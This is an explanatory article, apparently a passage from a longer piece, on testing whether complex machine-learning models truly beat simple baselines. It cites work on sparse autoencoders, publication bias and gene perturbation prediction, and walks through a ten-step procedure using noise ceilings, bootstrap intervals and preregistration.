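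The researchers also replaced the layers with 25 sets of random numbers. The best set had an average AUC of 0.64, although none contained any information about depression. When they kept the real layers but shuffled the diagnoses, the best layer averaged 0.59. This figure is probably lower because the layers of one network resemble each other, so trying 25 of them gives fewer independent chances to score well by luck. The inflation was larger with fewer participants, rising from 0.08 with 140 people to 0.14 with 40.

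The same fault appears in research on brain recordings. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports that choosing the network layer on separate data instead of the test data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, a middle layer had seemed better than the network's final output only because the researchers had chosen it on the test data.

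Choosing the best version of each method favours the method with more versions. A deep network has many layers to choose from, and developers can vary its size, training time and random starting weights, while a logistic regression has few settings. When Pérez-Toro and colleagues made the choice fairly, a small model using 119 measures of voice quality, timing and emotion had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for the best of the five networks. The inflation also appeared in Italian speech, but this ranking comes from one collection of interviews, so it is less certain.

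A separate test set does not help much if it is tiny. The five networks ranked in almost exactly the reverse order on the official test set for the English interviews, which has 47 speakers. Whisper had come last with an AUC of 0.54, but scored 0.77 there. One of the civil war papers had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data. It reported an AUC of 0.85, for which Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95.

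### Missing baselines in research on AI systems

Researchers who study the inside of language models have learned the same lesson. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, as a combination of a few features from among many thousands. Researchers hope each feature will match a recognisable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, so that they can detect the concept or make the model talk about it.

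Few early studies tested whether this worked better than something simpler. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested it for 500 concepts at each of four layers in two of Google's Gemma models. Its simplest method averages the model's activity over texts that contain a concept, subtracts the average over texts that don't, and measures how far a new text's activity lies in that direction. A linear probe is a logistic regression on the same activity. The researchers also tried to steer the models, that is, to make their answers include the concept. They scored each answer from 0 to 2, and it scored well only if it was also fluent and relevant.

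| Method | Detecting a concept (AUC) | Steering the model (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The comparison behind the detection scores of 0.942 and 0.695 is not entirely fair to sparse autoencoders. The simple methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept, while the autoencoder relied on an automatically written description of each feature. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions explain some of its low score. When they used the labelled examples to choose the feature, the autoencoder almost matched the simple methods. But counting words, which doesn't require looking inside the model,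 worked about as well.

For steering, prompting the model worked far better than any method based on averages, probes or autoencoders. Labelled examples did not help the autoencoder. Simple methods were not always better, since the linear probe did worse than the autoencoder.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested detection more thoroughly, on 113 datasets. For each dataset, they used separate data to pick the best of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and nearest neighbours. They then added probes built on sparse autoencoders to the choices and picked again, to see whether test scores improved. They picked the new probes for 14 of the datasets, but the average test score fell slightly.

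Kantamneni and colleagues expected the autoencoders to help when data were scarce or unbalanced, since a few meaningful features should be easier to learn from than thousands of raw numbers, but on average the autoencoders brought no improvement in either situation. Logistic regression also did better than the autoencoder probes when some labels were wrong, and usually when the test texts differed from the training texts. The autoencoders seemed useful for finding faulty labels and misleading patterns in the datasets, but the researchers then got similar results with simpler methods.

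In response to AxBench, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering. Its evidence comes from tests of two layers of the larger Gemma model, with labels from Stack Exchange forums. These tests don't affect the results on detection, where a linear probe remains the standard for comparison if labelled examples are available. Without labels, a probe can't be trained, but a sparse autoencoder may still reveal concepts that nobody had thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues say their results don't rule out other uses of sparse autoencoders.

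### Incentives and unpublished failures

If researchers publish their successes and leave out their failures, a field can look successful even when every published comparison is fair. Some evidence suggests that this happens in machine learning for partial differential equations. McGreivy and Hakim took a random sample of papers in the field. Of the 232 abstracts that mentioned a positive or negative result, 220 (94.8%) mentioned only positive ones, and none mentioned only negative ones. That share of positive-only abstracts is unusually high compared with other sciences.

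McGreivy and Hakim also compared their 76 papers with a random sample of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which are known to be slower than standard solvers on these problems. A speed comparison with a standard method appeared in 80% of the first group's abstracts but only 8% of the second's. They conclude that researchers report speed when it makes their method look good and otherwise leave it out.

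That may be true, but this comparison is not quite fair. The 76 papers were in the first group only because they reported a speed comparison, so a large difference was almost guaranteed. Only seven of the physics-informed papers reported such a comparison anywhere, and five of those (71%) put it in the abstract, close to the 80% in the first group. The researchers may also have been interested in something other than speed. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of biased reporting but not proof.

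The reasons for biased reporting are mostly conjecture. McGreivy and Hakim suggest that journals and conferences prefer positive results, that careers in the field depend on machine learning being useful, and that well-meaning researchers are more interested in where it works than in where it doesn't. Kapoor and Narayanan blame hype and weak reporting standards, and point to a study which found that results that failed to replicate had more citations than results that held up. None of these studies measured how much incentives change what a researcher reports.

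Lack of knowledge could explain many of the same errors. Even specialists find it hard to predict which solver will be fastest for a particular equation, and a machine learning researcher may not know the best one. But if ignorance were the only cause, some mistakes should make the new method look worse than it is. McGreivy and Hakim could not test this, because they checked whether comparisons were fair only in papers that claimed a win. Kapoor and Narayanan checked all twelve civil war papers and found errors only in the four where the complex model won. With only four papers, this pattern could be chance. It could also arise without dishonesty if researchers look harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them.

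## How can you check whether a complex model adds anything?

You can compare the complex model with the best simple method on cases that are new in the same way future cases will be. You can then check whether its predictions differ from the simple method's in the right places. The ten steps below explain how, using an invented example.

A lab has turned down 360 genes in a line of cells, one gene at a time. It trains several models on 300 of these perturbations and holds out the other 60. On those 60, a deep model's average error is 5.7 and the best simple method's is 6.0.

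### 1. Choose the metric before seeing any results

The lab is looking for genes whose suppression would reverse a disease's effect on gene activity. The disease changes the activity of 1,000 genes, and the lab can afford to test 20 new candidates. It needs to know both the direction and the size of each change, so it scores models by their average squared error on those 1,000 genes only. It also decides that the deep model must lower this error by at least 0.5 to be worth its cost.

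The lab writes down its choice of metric before training anything, because researchers who choose later can pick whichever metric favours their model. If a researcher compares two equally good models on ten unrelated metrics, there is about a 40% chance that at least one difference will be significant at the usual 5% level. Metrics can also disagree because they measure different things. On cancer cell lines, Mao and colleagues found that PRNet was best at identifying the affected genes, while another model, BioLORD, was best at predicting overall expression.

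### 2. Give the simple methods the same chance

Predicting no change gives an error of 10.0, the mean baseline 8.0, ridge regression 6.6 and a random forest 6.0. If the lab had compared the deep model only with the mean baseline, it would have reported a 29% reduction in error. The reduction is 5% when the deep model is compared with the random forest.

Every method gets the same 300 perturbations, the same databases of gene functions and the same number of tuning attempts. If only the deep model had the databases, the lab couldn't tell whether the network or the extra information had helped. After this comparison, the lab can run a second one in which each method uses whatever inputs suit it best.

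The lab uses part of the training data to choose the random forest as its main baseline. Choosing the best of several baselines by their scores on the 60 test cases would make the chosen one look better than it is.

### 3. Split the data by what will be new

A lab that will use the model on genes nobody has perturbed should put each gene entirely in training or entirely in testing, even if the data include several perturbations of that gene. A hospital that wants predictions for new patients should split by patient, or by site if other hospitals will use the model. Forecasters should train on earlier dates and test on later ones.

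A new gene can still closely resemble a training gene, so the lab also measures how far each test gene is from its nearest training gene, for example by comparing embeddings of their proteins. Mao and colleagues compared random splits with splits that deliberately held out less familiar cancer cell lines. Averaged over nine models, the overlap between the predicted and real top 50 genes was 21% lower on the less familiar lines. The correlation was only 3% lower and the squared error was slightly better, so a lab that reported only squared error would have missed the problem.

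Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiModBench*, give a formula that shows why distance matters. If a method predicts a new gene's effect by copying the measured effect of its nearest training gene, then:

expected squared error ≤ L²δ² + v

Here δ is the distance between the two genes' embeddings, L is the most the true effect can change per unit of distance, and v is the noise in the copied measurement. Doubling the distance quadruples the first term. But if the embeddings miss the relevant biology, L is large and even a close neighbour may be a poor guide. Huang and colleagues don't estimate L, so we can't use the formula to predict how large the error will be.

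A complex model may tie with a simple baseline only because the training set is too small. One study used kernel ridge regression on protein embeddings to predict the direction of the 100 largest changes in RPE1 cells. With 10% of the training genes, the model did no better than the mean baseline. It got 1.33 more directions right per 100 than the baseline with 25% of the genes, and 2.38 more with all of them. Repeating the comparison with 25% and 50% of the training data shows whether the gap grows as data is added.

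### 4. Estimate the noise ceiling

The lab measured many cells for each perturbation, so it can split them at random into two halves and compare the averages. If the mean squared difference between the halves is 8, the noise variance in the average of all the cells is a quarter of that, or 2.0, so even a perfect model would have an error of about 2.0. The random forest's error is 6.0 and the deep model's is 5.7, so the deep model's skill score relative to the random forest is (6.0 − 5.7) / (6.0 − 2.0), or 0.075.

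When the metric is a correlation, researchers commonly use one of two formulas:

ceiling = √(2r / (1 + r))

ceiling = √((V − N) / V)

In the first formula, r is the correlation between the two halves, and the Spearman–Brown correction accounts for each half having twice the noise of the full data. The second is the ceiling formula given earlier, rewritten with quantities the lab can measure. V is the variance of the measured changes across genes, and N is the noise variance. In the example, r is 0.67, V is 10 and N is 2, and both formulas give 0.89.

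A common mistake is to leave out the square root, which gives 0.80. That is how well a second full experiment would correlate with the first. A perfect model has no noise of its own, so it can reach 0.89. *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs for Finding Simple Yet Effective Transcriptomic Perturbation Predictors* (2026) uses a different correction, 1 − (1 − r)/√2, which gives 0.76 here. That value also estimates the agreement between two noisy experiments, so a very good model could exceed it.

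Maier and colleagues worked out when ceiling estimates are inaccurate. Noise that the two halves share is counted as signal, which makes the ceiling estimate too high. The lab should split its control cells as well, because if both halves subtract the same control average, the random error in that average cancels out when the halves are compared. If half of the noise came from the control cells, using the same average would lead the lab to estimate a noise variance of 1.0 instead of 2.0. The ceiling estimate can also be too high when effects are very weak, because the usual calculation replaces negative estimates of the signal with zero.

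The estimated ceiling is too low if the response itself varies between repeats, perhaps because the lab ran them on different days. In that case, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range. If the deep model's correlation is 0.66 and the ceiling is between 0.89 and 1, the model's correlation is 66% to 74% of the best possible.

Researchers without replicates can use the known error of their measurements. In *Are we fitting data or noise?*, Crusius, Cipcigan and Biggin (2024) added random noise of that size to the measured values in nine chemistry and materials science datasets, then scored each noisy copy against the original. The same measurement error, 0.69 log units, allowed a correlation of 0.95 on binding strengths that spanned 9.75 units, but only 0.89 on a set that spanned 6 units.

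On three of the nine datasets, published models beat the estimated limit. Crusius and colleagues suggest these models may be fitting noise. But fitting noise in the training data doesn't help a model predict independent test data, so leakage or an overestimated measurement error seems more likely.

### 5. Check that the metric can tell good predictions from bad ones

A shuffled or average prediction should score badly, and a repeated experiment should score well. These are the errors in the example:

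| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Deep model, with its predictions shuffled among the perturbations | 10.3 |
| Mean baseline | 8.0 |
| Random forest | 6.0 |
| Deep model | 5.7 |
| Second experiment of the same size | 4.0 |
| Perfect model | 2.0 |

The metric passes here, but it would fail if the lab had measured only a quarter as many cells. The noise variance would then be 8, the mean baseline's error 14 and the second experiment's error 16, so a real measurement would score worse than an average, as happened in *Diversity by Design*. To fix this, the lab would have to measure more cells or give more weight to the strongly affected genes.

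Calibration also shows how strongly squared error favours predictions close to the average. Huang and colleagues started from the average response in K562 cells and moved it gradually towards a real replicate. Squared error was lowest only 20% of the way, because beyond that point the replicate's noise added more error than its information removed. Correlation and the overlap among the top 20 genes kept improving all the way to the replicate. A lab that uses squared error should therefore also report a metric that doesn't depend on the size of the predictions.

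Huang and colleagues then shuffled the values among the genes. Most metrics got worse, but the energy distance and the Wasserstein distance did not change. In the form they tested, these two metrics compare only the overall distribution of values, so if the true changes in three genes are 3, 0 and 0, a prediction of 0, 0 and 3 gets a perfect score.

The same kind of check works for measurements. *Chem-PerturbBridge* (2026) compares the agreement between two measurements of the same drug with the agreement between measurements of different drugs, at the same dose and time and in the same cell type. A correlation of 0.5 between measurements of the same drug means little if measurements of different drugs correlate at 0.4.

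### 6. Compare the methods case by case

For each of the 60 perturbations, the lab subtracts the deep model's error from the random forest's. These differences average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is therefore 1.5/√60, or 0.19, and the 95% interval runs from −0.08 to 0.68. The deep model could be slightly worse than the random forest, or better by more than the 0.5 the lab hoped for.

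A bootstrap gives a similar interval without assuming that the average gain follows a bell curve. A program draws 60 perturbations at random from the original 60 with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their gains. It does this 10,000 times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

The program has to draw whole perturbations, not individual genes, because genes that work together tend to have similar errors. The 60 perturbations contain 60,000 gene measurements. If the gains of genes within a perturbation have a correlation of 0.05, the true standard error is about seven times what it would be for independent measurements. Treating every gene as independent would give an interval of 0.25 to 0.35, and the lab would wrongly conclude that the improvement was certain.

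Huang and colleagues used six different splits of the RPE1 data, so some genes were in several test sets. Their bootstrap resampled genes, keeping each gene's results together. Kernel ridge regression got 2.31 more directions right per 100 than the mean baseline, with an interval of 1.45 to 3.18. It had no detectable advantage in K562 cells.

The lab's interval treats the two trained models as fixed, but a different training set might have changed the result. In *Practically Significant Method Comparison Protocols for Machine Learning in Small Molecule Drug Discovery*, Ash, Wognum and colleagues (2025) compare testing on a single split to running a laboratory experiment once. For datasets of 500 to 100,000 molecules, they recommend dividing the data into five parts in five different ways and, for each division, testing on each part in turn. They consider the 25 resulting scores independent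 enough for statistical tests, though the training sets overlap. They also warn that a statistically significant difference may be too small to affect which molecules a chemist decides to make. The lab's threshold of 0.5 is meant to exclude such differences.

Forecasts need a different calculation, because one storm or recession can affect several errors in a row. The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a test for this in 1995, now called the Diebold–Mariano test:

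DM = (average gain) / √((γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …) / T)

Here T is the number of forecasts, γ₀ is the variance of the gains, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the covariances between gains one and two steps apart. A value beyond about ±2 suggests a real difference. If the lab's 60 gains came from weekly forecasts, with a correlation of 0.4 between gains in neighbouring weeks and none between weeks further apart, the interval would widen to −0.21 to 0.81.

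### 7. Test the added value directly

The average gain doesn't show whether the deep model contains information that the baseline lacks. A regression across all the predictions can test this:

truth − baseline = slope × (model − baseline) + error

One check is to regress the baseline's errors (observed value minus baseline prediction) on the model's departures from the baseline (model prediction minus baseline prediction). If the slope is near zero, the departures are unrelated to the baseline's errors and the model adds nothing. If the slope is 1, the departures are the right size on average.

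| Case | Truth | Baseline | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

To find the slope, we multiply each departure by the baseline's mistake, add the products, and divide by the sum of the squared departures. For model A, this is (1×2 + 2×1 + 2×1 + 1×2) / (1 + 4 + 4 + 1), or 0.8. All the products are positive because each departure has the same sign as the baseline's mistake. For model B, the products are 2, −2, −2 and 2, which add up to 0, so its slope is 0. The two models' predictions vary equally, but only model A's contain useful information.

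The slope also determines which method has the lower squared error:

model error − baseline error = (1 − 2 × slope) × (average squared departure)

The model beats the baseline only if the slope is above 0.5. If the slope is between 0 and 0.5, the model contains useful information but predicts worse than the baseline because its departures from the baseline are too large. Multiplying those departures by the slope and adding the result to the baseline would then give better predictions than either method alone.

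In the lab's data, the average squared departure is 1.5 and the slope is 0.6. If the departures are about equally large for every perturbation, the interval for the gain corresponds to slopes between 0.47 and 0.73. So the lab can be fairly confident that the deep model adds information to the random forest, but not that the deep model is better. A blend with 60% of the weight on the deep model would have an error of 5.46 on these perturbations, though the lab should choose the weight using other data to avoid underestimating the error.

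Noise in the measured outcomes makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it. A poor baseline is a bigger problem. If its predictions are noisy, almost any smoother prediction, even the training average, will correct some of the baseline's mistakes and get a positive slope.

### 8. Report easy and hard cases separately

Suppose the random forest is already close to the noise limit on 40 perturbations and far from it on the other 20. The deep model's average gain is −0.15 on the 40 and 1.2 on the 20, or 0.3 overall. If the gains on the 20 have a standard deviation of 2.0, the interval for their average is about 0.3 to 2.1. The deep model would then be clearly useful for the hard cases, which the overall average doesn't show. Baseline Saturation, the measure in *Where Simple Baselines Fail*, is one way to form the groups. The lab should form them with one half of the cells and score the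 models on the other half.

To benefit from this, the lab has to know which new genes will be hard before it perturbs them, so groups based on information available in advance are more useful. Mao and colleagues grouped test pairs of genes by how many of the two had appeared in training. Among the genes that responded most strongly, models got the direction of the response wrong about 36% of the time when neither had appeared, 29% when one had and 23% when both had. The lab could similarly group its genes by their distance from the nearest training gene.

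### 9. Remove or randomise the expensive part

If a deep model beats the baseline, the component that took the most computation may not be the reason. A lab can test a component with an ablation, which means removing or scrambling it and retraining the model. Suppose the baseline has an error of 6.0 and a pretrained network has an error of 5.7. If the same network trained from random starting weights has an error of 5.72, pretraining contributed only 0.02 of the 0.3 gain. If the error rises to 6.1 when the lab shuffles the links in the model's gene network, the information in those links mattered. The lab should retune each altered model and train it several times, because even identical networks give slightly different results when their random starting weights differ.

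Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026), in *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category*, randomised the embeddings of Geneformer, scGPT and UCE. The task was to estimate how strongly each perturbation had changed the cells. These are the results for Geneformer, measured by R², the share of the variation that a method explains:

| Input | RPE1 | K562 |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer embeddings | 0.836 | 0.794 |
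| Measured changes in expression | 0.831 | 0.765 |
| Four numbers that summarise those changes | 0.727 | 0.578 |
| Random numbers | 0.659 | 0.542 |
| Geneformer embeddings, shuffled among the cases | 0.644 | 0.532 |

The embeddings did much better than random numbers, so they contain real information. But they were barely better than the measured changes, which don't require a foundation model. Comparing them only with random numbers would have missed this, so an ablation also needs a strong baseline. The task was also fairly easy, because the inputs and the outcome came from the same measurements. The result doesn't show how well the embeddings would predict a perturbation that nobody has tried.

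### 10. Confirm the result on new data

By this point, the lab has looked at its 60 test cases many times, and some of its choices may fit them by chance. The lab should write down its final model, metric and criterion for success, ideally in a public registry, and then test the model once on new perturbations.

Before the final test of Geneformer, Shoeibi and Yousefi decided that it would count as clearly better than the baseline only if R² rose by at least 0.02 on average and in at least four of five training runs. The increase reached 0.02 in one run on the RPE1 data and three on the K562 data, so Geneformer did not meet the rule on either dataset. But the bootstrap interval for the increase on the K562 data was 0.017 to 0.044, which is above zero, so without a rule fixed in advance, researchers could easily have reported that result as a success.

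Shoeibi and Yousefi later applied the same rule to scGPT and UCE, which both scored below the baseline on both datasets. The official verdict for all three models was still "partial" replication, because all three beat the random controls. The test data came from a single earlier study, and the researchers can't rule out that the models saw it in pretraining.

The confirmation needs enough perturbations to detect the gain. If the true gain is 0.3, another 60 would give an interval above zero only about a third of the time. The lab would need about 200 to raise that chance to 80%. It could also test its original decision by using the deep model to choose ten of the 20 candidates and the random forest to choose the other ten, without telling the experimenters which model chose each one. Testing 20 candidates could detect only a large difference, but the lab planned to test that many anyway.

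### The REFORMS checklist

Other researchers can check a comparison only if the paper says how its authors made it. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*, drew up a checklist for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on 32 items in eight sections:

| Section | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
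| Study goals | Which population the claim covers, and why the study uses machine learning |
| Computational reproducibility | Data, code, computing environment, instructions and a script that reproduces the results |
| Data quality | Sources, sample size, missing values, the definition of the outcome, and whether the data represent the population |
| Preprocessing | Which cases they excluded, and every change they made to the raw data |
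| Modelling | Every model they trained, how they tuned and selected models, and why the baselines are appropriate |
| Leakage | How they kept test data out of training, what they did about duplicates and related cases, and why each input is legitimate |
| Metrics and uncertainty | Why the metric suits the task, how uncertain the scores are, and why any statistical tests are appropriate |
| Generalisability | Evidence that the findings hold elsewhere, and where they probably don't |

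The checklist covers much of the procedure above, but it doesn't include a noise ceiling or a check that the metric can distinguish good predictions from bad ones. Completing it requires authors to justify their choices, but doesn't guarantee that those choices are good. Kapoor and colleagues say the checklist is less useful when researchers can easily verify a prediction in the laboratory.

Checklists may still improve research. In 2018, about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, included code and data. The conference introduced a checklist the following year, and the share rose to over 75%, though other changes may have contributed. Sharing code isn't always enough to make results reproducible. The editors of a special issue on the Fragile Families Challenge spent 13 months trying to reproduce the issue's twelve papers and succeeded with seven.

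### Where the procedure can mislead

A baseline can win on a metric that has little to do with the decision. The lab scores the average error over 1,000 genes, but it needs a good list of 20 candidates. A deep model could tie with the random forest on error and still rank the most promising genes higher. Calibrating the metric wouldn't reveal this, because a metric can separate averages from replicates perfectly well without measuring how well a model picks candidates.

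A tie on one task is also weak evidence about other tasks. The deep model might be better in a different cell type, or better at identifying which of its predictions are uncertain. Its embeddings might be useful for something the lab never tested. Each of these claims needs its own baseline, and developers whose model has just tied on its main task have a strong incentive to look for another task on which it wins.

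The choice of model depends on more than accuracy. The deep model's estimated gain of 0.3 is below the lab's threshold of 0.5, so the lab would probably keep the random forest for now. Another lab that already had the deep model running might reasonably use it for the same gain. A third might prefer the ridge regression, despite its error of 6.6, because a biologist can read its weights and notice when one makes no sense.
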